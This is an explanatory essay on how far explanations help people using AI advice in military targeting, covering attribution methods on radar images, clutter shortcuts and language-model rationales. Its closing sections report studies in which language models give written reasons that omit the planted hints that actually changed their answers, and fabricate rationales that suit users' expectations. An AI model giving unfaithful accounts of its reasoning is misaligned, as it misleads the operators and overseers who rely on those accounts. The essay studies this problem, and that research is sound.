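# What explanations can and cannot do for people using AI advice in military decisions

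## AI advice in military decisions and what counts as an explanation

A military decision-support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to the person making a decision. Programmers built the first ones in the 1970s from hand-written decision trees. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which the software fits its own rules to examples that developers supply. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, lists tasks that governments and companies have proposed for this software, including mapping friendly and enemy forces, choosing targets for artillery, organising the response to mass casualties, generating courses of action and forecasting popular uprisings.

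Speed is a large part of the appeal of AI advice. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites an experiment in which a planning tool cut one planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

Much of the newer software is opaque, meaning people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods meant to make an AI system's outputs understandable to people. Whether these methods help someone who must decide on an attack, or answer for one afterwards, depends on the kind of explanation they provide, and "explanation" can mean several quite different things.

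### Advice and weapons

An autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who decides what to do with it. Writers on the subject distinguish these systems by the person's place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human off the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

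Decision support has attracted less regulation than autonomous weapons, perhaps because it keeps a human in the loop by definition. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets. Yet the same target-recognition program can advise an analyst or steer a weapon, so the distinction is less clear than the policy implies. Many governments and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which means that people understand a system and can influence it well enough to be responsible for what it does. A person who approves every output without being able to judge any of them is in the loop but does not have that control.

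The stakes also differ between kinds of AI advice. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one military system often doesn't apply to another, so critics should name the system they mean. A program that translates intercepted radio traffic may misread a dialect. A program that nominates people or buildings for attack can make similar mistakes, and it also lets its users delegate the gravest part of the decision.

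### From sensor to order

Advice can pass through several programs before it reaches an analyst, as in this invented case. A drone films a long truck parked beside a warehouse at the edge of a town. A computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures of vehicles classifies the truck as a "missile launcher". A second program combines this sighting with a radar track and radio signals from the same spot. A third ranks the truck against other possible targets, proposes a weapon and estimates the harm to nearby civilians. The analyst's screen shows the result in one line: "This vehicle is a missile launcher. Strike it with artillery."

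The analyst then looks at the footage, searches for a second source and checks the site against the list of places that forces may not strike. A legal adviser may comment. The commander approves or refuses. After approval, software may pass the decision on. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military's Maven Smart System sends target information and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them. Air strikes planned in advance take longer. Staff nominate the target, match it with weapons and aircraft and enter it in a daily tasking order, in a cycle that runs to 72 hours. People may therefore have days or only minutes to ask why the system called the truck a launcher.

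In the ICRC report, Holland Michel worries most about merging these steps. When one program does the work of several analysts, the person at the end can only accept or reject the whole result, and an early mistake affects every later step. Merging also complicates explanation, because the reasons given for the final output may cover only the ranking and not the original label, on which everything else depends.

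The reviewing analyst is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Probasco and colleagues cite the crews of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems as documented cases. The danger is over-reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is wrong. Distrust is also a risk. Holland Michel notes that operators who have seen a single faulty output may disregard later correct ones, such as a warning that civilians are near the target. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Experimenters test for this by giving people a mix of correct and incorrect advice.

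### Why learned systems are opaque

Some decision-support tools are transparent. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, for example, applies a formula that anyone can check. Holland Michel contrasts two ways of building a missile-warning tool. Programmers can write down the criteria (size, altitude, speed, trajectory), or they can train a model on thousands or millions of examples and let it find its own criteria. He writes that each of the trained model's millions of parameters amounts to an assumption about what the observed characteristics mean.

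He also argues that randomness makes it harder to tell why a learned model gave a particular output, since it may give different outputs for the same input. Some models do behave this way, but randomness is not the underlying problem. An image classifier with fixed parameters will normally give the same picture the same score every time, and this does not make it any easier to understand.

Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among XAI researchers that learned systems are opaque because of their inner complexity and their "sub-symbolic" nature. Complexity is a matter of size. A rule book of ten million lines, each as plain as "if the vehicle is longer than nine metres, add two points", would be too long for anyone to take in as a whole. An investigator could still look up any line and understand it, and a good summary would help.

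The sub-symbolic problem is that a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers rather than readable rules. What it has learned about launchers may be spread over many units, each of which also helps to recognise other things, and there may be no single unit that stands for "wheel" or "launch tube". A much smaller network could have the same problem, and printing out every number in it would not help. Someone has to translate the numbers into concepts that people use, and that translation can be wrong in ways that a summary of readable rules is not.

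The received view of why deep neural networks are opaque may be too simple. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* examines five common properties of these networks and argues that each of two kinds of opacity stems from only one of them. If so, some of the properties that people blame for opacity don't cause it, and an explanation method that targets one of those will achieve little.

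### Five explanations of one launcher

The simplest thing the analyst might see beside the label is a confidence score, as in "missile launcher, 0.87". The number reflects how closely the picture matches patterns from training. The analyst can safely read it as an 87 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher only if someone has checked the system's scores against known outcomes in similar conditions. Holland Michel cites a 2021 press report on a US Air Force targeting AI with a supposed success rate of 90 per cent and a real one nearer 25. At best, a score helps the analyst decide how carefully to examine the picture; it doesn't explain why the system chose the label.

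Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Some methods compute the scores by hiding patches of an image and recording how the output changes. The scores for an image are usually shown as a heat map, which here is bright over the long cylinder on the truck bed and dark elsewhere. If the bright area were on the warehouse wall, the analyst would have good reason to distrust the label. A bright area on the cylinder is harder to interpret because the map shows only location, and the network may have responded to the cylinder's shape, its shadow or the texture of its paint.

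A contrastive explanation gives the reason a system chose one option rather than a specific alternative. For example, a system might label a truck a launcher rather than a fuel tanker because of the hinged arm behind the cab. If the arm were painted out of the picture, the label would be "tanker". This explanation suits an analyst who is deciding between those two labels, but its usefulness depends on which alternative is chosen. A competent enemy would use a decoy, and ruling out a tanker doesn't show whether the truck is one.

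Example-based explanation shows past cases that the model treats as similar to the current one. The screen might display the six nearest training pictures, four of launchers and two of lorries carrying pipes. The analyst can judge the likeness by eye. If all six pictures come from open desert and this truck stands in a town, the analyst also learns that the training data may include few similar vehicles in towns, which the heat map would not have shown.

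The fifth kind is a written rationale, which is a set of reasons in ordinary language that a language model gives with its answer. For example, it might say, "The vehicle's length, its raised cylindrical load and its position near a supply road are consistent with a mobile launcher." This is the easiest of the five kinds to read and to paste into a report, but it is itself an output of an opaque system. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models fabricate rationales that match what users expect rather than how the model reached its answer, and that such rationales can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

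### Causes, reasons and forecasts

That warning concerns faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to the reader. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If the network labelled the truck by the tyre tracks around it, a heat map highlighting the tracks would be faithful but look absurd, and it would help the analyst far more than a sensible paragraph about launch tubes. A reader cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful, so someone has to test the explanation method against the model.

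Even a perfectly faithful explanation gives only the causes of an output, not a justification, which is a reason why an act is right or lawful. Holland Michel gives the example of SKYNET, a US data-analysis program that gave a well-known journalist a high probability of belonging to al-Qaeda because of his location and phone use. An accurate account of that score would have listed his journeys and calls, which caused the score but were no reason to attack a man whose work was to travel and talk to people in al-Qaeda. When a system correctly labels a truck as a launcher, the commander must still judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, a judgement that the ICRC insists a human must make.

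Understanding one output also differs from knowing how the system will behave next time. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, treats these as two demands, that AI should do what people expect and that it should do so for intelligible reasons. Predictability is how well a user can anticipate a system's behaviour in given conditions. One operator may know from trials that the vision model misses launchers under netting without knowing why, while another may have a good explanation of the model's output on today's image without knowing how it will perform in snow.

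For an operator in a hurry, being told when a model is likely to be wrong can be more useful than an explanation of its output. In June 2015 an air strike on a bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. Planners had used a model of collateral damage that left out secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off material inside the target. An account of how the model reached its low estimate would have helped only if it had revealed that omission. The planners needed a plain statement of the model's limits and a reminder that a bomb factory lay outside them.

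Probasco and colleagues mostly emphasize understanding the system as a whole. They want commanders to ask what a system is intended to do, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well people and the machine perform together. They note that a model that has learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston may do badly on pictures from Russia or Germany. None of their five recommendations calls for an explanation of individual outputs. They recommend criteria for when to use a system, training and qualification of operators, regular certification of units, an officer responsible for AI, and records of incidents.

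Holland Michel argues in the ICRC report that a good track record does not by itself prove that people met their legal obligations. He imagines a series of strikes on a system's advice that harm no civilians, though nobody in the chain of command understands how the system works. He has a point, since the obligations concern how people decide as well as what results. But a heat map would not necessarily have solved the problem. Knowledge of the system's limits, or a second source of intelligence, might have helped more.

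### Who is asking

Calls for "transparency" in military AI tend to run these things together. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on international discussions of the subject, finds explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability all under that one word. It helps to ask who wants the explanation. For the truck by the warehouse there are at least five answers:

- The developer asks which patterns in the data produced the label, and whether a change to the data or the model would remove an error. Developers have time, technical training and access to the model, so even a crude heat map may be useful to them.
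- The operator or analyst asks whether this label is right, here, with the time available.
- The commander asks whether the system is fit for this operation and whether the known facts permit an attack. Lawyers press the point further: the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) opens with the question whether an AI process with an inexplicable outcome can count as "discriminating", that is, able to tell lawful targets from civilians.
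- The investigator asks afterwards who saw what, and when. This calls for records of the output and of its provenance: where each piece of data came from, how old it was and who checked it.
- The people harmed, or their families, ask why it happened to them, who decided, and who will answer for it. A list of influential pixels would be close to an insult. They are owed a justification, or an admission that there was none.

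## Feature attributions for radar images of military vehicles

When people ask why a system labelled a truck a launcher, the developer has the best chance of learning something from a feature attribution. Research on radar images of military vehicles is a good test of how much developers can learn, because many networks in that field share a fault that does not show in their high test scores.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground from radar echoes, at night and in any weather. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where it blocked the beam. The speckled return from the surrounding grass and soil is called clutter. Few people read these images well. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) argues that telling similar images apart takes long training, and proposes an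 AI assistant for the analysts who do this work.

The usual collection of radar images of military vehicles is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle, including T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network learns from images taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and then identifies the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Recent networks get about 99 per cent right. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies on recognising targets in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images still use MSTAR.

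In this collection, the ground around each type of vehicle differs slightly from the ground around the others, and the same differences appear in the training and test images. A network can therefore get part of its score by recognising the ground instead of the vehicle. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, lists this among the collection's major flaws.

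### Three ways to score the parts of an image

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) sets out gradient saliency for image networks. The software runs an image through the network and takes the score for one label, such as "T-72". It then works backwards through the layers, without changing the network's weights, to find how much that score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. It plots the size of each change, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, as a map. If F is the score and x is the brightness of a pixel, the pixel's saliency is |∂F/∂x|.

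Maps of single pixels are noisy. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, instead uses one of the network's last convolutional layers, whose channels respond to larger patterns. It averages the gradient over each channel to get a weight, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarser but smoother map (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Both methods describe the effect of tiny changes. Where the score has levelled off, a small change to part of the vehicle may barely affect it, so the map can be dark over that part even though the network depends on it.

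LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes large changes and needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They make many copies of it with different patches greyed out at random, and ask the model to score every copy. Then they fit a simple formula to the results:

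score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and likewise for the other patches. Copies close to the original count for more in the fitting, and the formula can use only a few patches. The weights w are the explanation. They hold only for images close to this one, and they cannot capture some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro", which no list of patches can explain.

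Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are regions of the image and the payoff is the score. Let N be the set of n regions, and let v(A) be the score when only the regions in A are visible. The share of region i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

with the sum running over every set A that leaves out i. The second bracket is what region i adds to the regions already showing. The first is the fraction of all possible orders of uncovering the regions in which exactly the members of A come before i. A region's share is thus its average contribution over all orders.

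### A worked example

An invented image of a tank has three regions: target (T), shadow (S) and clutter (C). The score for the correct label is 0 when all three are covered. With one region visible, the score is 0.50 for T, 0.10 for S and 0.40 for C. With two visible, it is 0.60 for TS, 0.80 for TC and 0.45 for SC. With all three visible, it is 0.90. The regions can be uncovered in six different orders.

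| Order | Target adds | Shadow adds | Clutter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, S, C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| T, C, S | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| S, T, C | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| S, C, T | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| C, T, S | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C, S, T | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.092 | 0.342 |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 0.90, the score of the whole image. Clutter contributes 0.342, or 38 per cent. The averaging matters because the regions give the network overlapping information, so clutter adds 0.40 to the score on its own but only 0.30 once the tank and its shadow are in view.

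### How much of the score is grass

In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) made this calculation for eight networks trained on MSTAR, three designed for radar and five general image classifiers. They used existing outlines to identify the target, shadow and clutter pixels. They covered regions with faint random noise, took the network's raw score for the correct vehicle, and averaged over five repetitions. Because shares can be negative, they expressed each as a percentage of the total with signs ignored.

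Clutter's share of a network's score ranged from 27 per cent in AM-CNN, a radar network, to 50 per cent in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a general classifier. In four of the eight networks, clutter counted for more than the vehicle. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, compared with 97.2 for AM-CNN, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on clutter. For four of the vehicle types, one of the other networks did better with the vehicle covered up than with it visible.

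Li and colleagues suspected that the networks used the clutter because the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness varied across vehicle types in the same way in training and test images. When they rescaled the clutter at random to break this pattern, its share fell. The larger networks still used the clutter, apparently through its texture, which rescaling does not change.

This is a limited success for feature attribution, because attribution did not discover the fault. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, recounts that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter. Shapley values added a common measure for comparing networks and a way to check a suspected cause.

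Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a frame of background clutter 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested a modern network on the frames alone. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A network given only the middle of the image scored 98.5 per cent, so the vehicle is enough for a high score, but nothing restricts a network trained on whole images to using only the vehicle.

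Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR collection to replace MSTAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya found that the network could use the background as a shortcut there too. With the vehicle removed, accuracy was 63.3 per cent, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. He then trained the network on two plain scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy dropped to 22.8 per cent with the whole image and 30.8 per cent with the vehicle alone, so the background made the network less accurate in unfamiliar places.

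Extra training on radar images did not stop SARATR-X from relying on the background. Its developers first trained it on about 180,000 SAR images, and it scored 79.2 per cent on the empty MSTAR frames, higher than Shaya's ordinary network. Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more. That goes slightly too far, because the score shows how much a network trained on empty frames can extract from clutter, and the same design trained on whole images might use less. The change of scene gives better evidence, since both networks did better there when they saw only the vehicle, by 8 points for the ordinary network and 9 for SARATR-X.

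### The developer's use and the operator's

A clutter share of 38 per cent gives a developer reason to act before anyone fields the network. The developer can paste the vehicles onto other backgrounds or collect images elsewhere, retrain, and compute the share again. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a similar situation on a small scale by deliberately training a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's maps, only three did, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so being asked again may explain some of the change, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

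An operator given the invented tank image, the label "T-72" and the three shares can't tell from them whether the tank is hostile. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) defines the task as finding an object and naming its category, and two armies at war may both drive T-72s. The shares also don't show why a region mattered. Li and colleagues had to run a separate experiment to learn whether brightness or texture was responsible, and an operator can't do that during a mission. Nor do the shares show that the label is doubtful, because on familiar ground the grass may lead to the right answer.

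*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in medicine. A radiologist has found a lesion in a mammogram and must decide whether to take a biopsy. A good saliency map highlights the lesion she has already seen. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025), the problem arises when engineers hand over a ranking of influential variables and believe they have given the reasons, while the people who must decide want to know what would change the prediction and whether they can trust the data in all conditions.

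Some of Shaya's other results would be more useful to an operator. He varied the angle from which the radar looks down while keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45.

He also tried a library with gaps, in which most vehicles had training images at the test angle and a few did not. When the nearest training images of the missing vehicles were 45 degrees away, the network recognised those vehicles 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no vehicle had images at the test angle. It labelled nearly 90 per cent of their images as one of the vehicles that did have images at that angle. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, although he counted labels and did not report confidence scores. He proposes that the software measure how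 far the viewing angle, which is always known, is from the nearest training image of each candidate vehicle, and pass the case to an analyst when the difference is large.

### Four ways attributions fail

A saliency map is useful to a developer only if it depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drawing the maps again at each stage. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave nearly the same maps for the randomized network as for the trained one. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

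A third outcome is more worrying for anyone who judges maps by eye. Maps made with a method called Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do give different explanations when the model's weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of this test also depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Afroogh and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues as showing that XAI methods give the same explanation whatever the model. Some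 methods do this on some tasks, and a developer can test a method before relying on it.

A map can pass that test and still give its reader very little information. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) prints two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. As with the cylinder on the launcher, the maps showed only a location. Rudin objects to the habit of publishing maps only for the correct label, since a reader who sees the husky map alone will find it convincing. An analyst can easily guard against this by asking for the map of a wrong label as well.

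Methods also disagree, as Afroogh and colleagues point out, sometimes because they measure different things. In the invented example, clutter contributes 0.40 alone, 0.30 as the last region added and 0.342 on average, and all three figures are correct. Disagreement can also arise because a method is unstable. LIME draws its altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in its explanations that users should not overlook. An operator with two conflicting maps and a few minutes cannot tell whether the methods are measuring different things or one of them is unstable.

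Attributions also depend on the baseline, which is whatever the software puts in place of a region it removes. Li and colleagues used noise partly because a radar shadow is already dark. Replacing the shadow with black would hardly have changed the image, so its share would have been near zero however much the network used it. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports testing several baselines for a method based on Shapley values. One measure of quality, which tracks how quickly the model's score recovers as the software restores the most important regions, was 0.875 with a grey fill and 0.786 with black. Satellite images caused most of the drop, because blacking out parts of them produced pictures unlike anything in the training data.

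### LIME on a chessboard

The same difficulty appears in planning. A NATO paper tried LIME on chess positions as a stand-in for military strategy. Chess seems to suit the method because each piece can be treated as a feature. A piece can be removed and the position evaluated again by a chess engine to measure the difference. Spinnato (2025) does this with Shapley values, borrowing the idea of removing pieces from chess teachers, who have pupils imagine the board without a certain piece.

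However, the king can't be removed, because a position without one is illegal. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* avoids this problem by also moving pieces to other squares. The adapted method performed about as well as the best existing techniques on 102 chess puzzles. But a piece's score still depends on how removing it affects the rest of the board. For example, removing a knight may open a line for a rook, and the knight's score then includes the effect of the rook's added mobility.

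A planner who deletes a bridge or a brigade from a digital map has the same problem, but has no rules to determine which of the resulting situations could occur. Chess is also simpler than war because both players see the whole board and there are no civilians. A method that works in chess may fail on a real plan, and even if it works, a list of important pieces would leave out the idea behind the move.

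### Whether to give up on explaining opaque models

Afroogh and colleagues think the field needs replacing rather than repair. They trace its troubles to five false assumptions:

- that explaining the algorithm is necessary for trust, or always helps it;
- that AI systems reason in the way people and scientists do;
- that knowledge, human or artificial, comes largely from computation over data;
- that an AI system can produce reliable knowledge without continuing checks by human experts;
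- that explanations lead users to trust a system to the right degree.

The first and last are claims about users, which experiments can test. The second applies to heat maps. Someone who sees a bright patch over a gun barrel will assume the network responded to it for the same reason a person would look there, but the reason may have been different. The third and fourth are harder to attribute to anyone, because a developer can compute the clutter share of a tank image without any theory of where human knowledge comes from.

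They add a logical argument about XAI, which they define as explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would not be opaque and nobody would need the second. If it does not match, a third model must explain the gap between them, and so on without end. The first half is sound, and Rudin makes the same point. The second half is weak, because a partial account needs only a measure of how far it can be trusted, not another model to explain it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME's fit can be estimated on the altered copies. The argument hardly applies to the study by Li and colleagues, who tested the original network directly, with regions covered and uncovered.

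Instead of explanations for users, Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify and certify what systems do. Doctors similarly rely on acetaminophen because of trials, though its mechanism is only partly understood. Afroogh and colleagues also accept that attribution tools help developers find faults, so they and the defenders of XAI disagree little about MSTAR.

Rudin proposes instead to build models that people can follow. She argues that an explanation that agrees with an opaque model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. A readable model need not be less accurate, either. Her best example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. She suspects that such cases are common,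 because where the data allow many different models of similar accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

That argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests. A pixel means nothing by itself, and Rudin grants that interpretability has no clear definition in computer vision. For images, she proposes prototype networks, which Chen, Li and colleagues developed. During training, the network picks out parts of training images as typical of a class, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. Given a new image, it measures how closely parts of it resemble those prototypes and chooses a label using a weighted sum of the similarities. The prototypes shown to the user are therefore the ones the network used. Rudin reports that such networks are harder to train than the opaque networks they are based on, but about as accurate.

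This removes the doubt about whether a separate explanation matches the model, but the difficulty with the husky and the flute remains, because the network learns its own measure of similarity. An analyst can see which patches it matched and still not know whether it matched them by shape, brightness or texture. Birds are also an easier case, since anyone can compare two pictures of a sparrow's head, while two clusters of radar points mean little to most people.

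Radar researchers have tried to start from features with a physical meaning. Some give the network both the image and the vehicle's scattering centres, which are the points that send back strong echoes. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) finds that current methods still lack reasoning that people can follow in terms of physical features, and proposes a new design to provide it.

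No such design would have prevented the MSTAR fault by itself. A prototype network trained on those images could learn patches of grass as its prototypes for a T-72. The developer would see the grass without relying on a separate explanation method that might be wrong, but would still have to find better images.

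## Language-model advisers that write their own reasons

A language model in military planning software can explain its own advice in prose that any officer can read, whereas a radar classifier outputs only a label and the explanation has to be computed separately. The language model may therefore help people who gain little from feature attribution. The main doubt is whether the reasons it writes reflect how it actually produced the advice.

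### Claude at Central Command

The best-documented case is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and used Anthropic's language model Claude in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Staff reached Claude through the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, language models appear to let staff question Maven in plain language, and the models can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections by computer-vision programs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Anthropic's chief executive lists similar uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the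 Department of War* (Amodei, 2026): intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, looks up facts, drafts plans and sends commands to drones. They warn that because it converses like a colleague, operators will use it for tasks nobody has tested it on.

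Questions about Claude's role increased after an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, and accounts of its part in choosing targets differ. According to The Decoder, The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Claude linked Maven's other programs and simplified the operator's work, but did not recommend targets directly. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, compares Claude to a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons.

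These accounts are compatible if "the system" in the Post's report means Maven as a whole, parts of which are older than any language model. But even a model that only summarises reports can affect which building a commander strikes, since the summary may be all the commander reads.

The details of Claude's use in planning, simulation and intelligence are not public, according to the Soufan Center (2026), a security research group. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that his news outlet obtained by suing the government. Many are heavily redacted, and in September he was still waiting for the papers on Anthropic's classified work. None of these officials and reporters describes what Claude wrote when a planner asked for its reasons, or any test of whether those reasons were faithful.

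The Pentagon has since replaced Claude in Maven, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Neither remark concerns the quality of the reasons these models give. Kahn expects people to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. They could also keep judging written rationales by what they learned from Claude's, although faithfulness varies a great deal between models.

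### How a model writes a reason

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At each step the model supplies

P(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, including any documents the software has retrieved, and w₁ to wₜ₋₁ are the tokens it has already written.

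Suppose an analyst asks a language model whether an enemy brigade will withdraw. The model writes "yes", and she asks why. The "yes" is now part of the text, and the model continues with words that are likely to follow it. Those words can't have caused the earlier answer, and nothing in the procedure forces them to match the calculation that produced it.

Many newer models write their reasoning first, as a "chain of thought", and then the answer. This is better because the model reads its own reasoning before it answers, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the answer still depends on the input x too. A phrase in one of the retrieved documents can raise the probability of "yes" directly, without appearing in the reasoning. It can also bias the reasoning towards "yes" from the first sentence, so that the model writes a plausible argument for a conclusion the phrase had already made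 more likely. Developers usually train models by rewarding correct answers and text that people like, and neither reward depends on whether the stated reasons match the calculation that produced the answer.

An attribution, by contrast, comes from an experiment on the model. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of a single sentence this way. They asked three small language models multiple-choice questions hundreds of times, with and without a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", sometimes replacing the professor with a friend or a dog. They then measured the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. An increase of 1 would raise a probability of 25 per cent to about 48 per cent.

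Suggestions attributed to a professor moved the models' answers most, and those attributed to a friend or a dog had nearly equal effects. More worrying for intelligence work, in the two models tested for this, a suggestion still raised the log-odds of the suggested answer when the prompt said its source was right 25 per cent of the time (chance with four options) or never. Explicit warnings not to trust a source reduced the effect but did not remove it. Intelligence staffs grade their sources for reliability, and these models would have given too little weight to a low grade. Larger models may do better.

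The measurement doesn't depend on anything the models wrote about themselves. But like the clutter share of a radar image, it measures the size of an influence and gives no reason to believe the answer. It also takes hundreds of runs, compared with one for a written rationale.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a model's rationale by asking it a question, recording its answer, and then asking again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer. The researchers then count how often, in these cases, the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

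*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. They planted biases in the prompt, for example by always putting the answers to sample questions in the same position or by attributing an answer to an authority. The biases changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. Probasco and colleagues base their warning about fabricated rationales on that study.

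Those models are now old, and developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. Anthropic's researchers tested two of these with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a reader can't assume that a detailed explanation is faithful.

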